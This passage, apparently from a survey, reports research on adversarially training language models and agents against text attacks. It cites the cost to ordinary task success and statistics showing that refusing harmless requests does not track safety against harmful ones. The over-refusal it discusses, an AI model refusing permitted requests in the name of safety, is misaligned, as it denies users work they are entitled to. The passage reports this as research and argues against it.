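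Models that use tools to carry out tasks also lose ability when they are trained against attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) trained two models against text attacks and measured their success on 97 ordinary tasks. Llama-8B's success rate fell from 40% to about 16% after supervised fine-tuning, and to between 26% and 30% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell less, and the drop was again smaller with reinforcement learning.

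Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Those models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the result doesn't show that a developer could make a given model more robust without making it less helpful. Hu and colleagues varied the training settings for a single model and found a trade-off between robustness and helpfulness, though DAT was still about as robust as the earlier methods when the model stayed nearly as helpful as the original.
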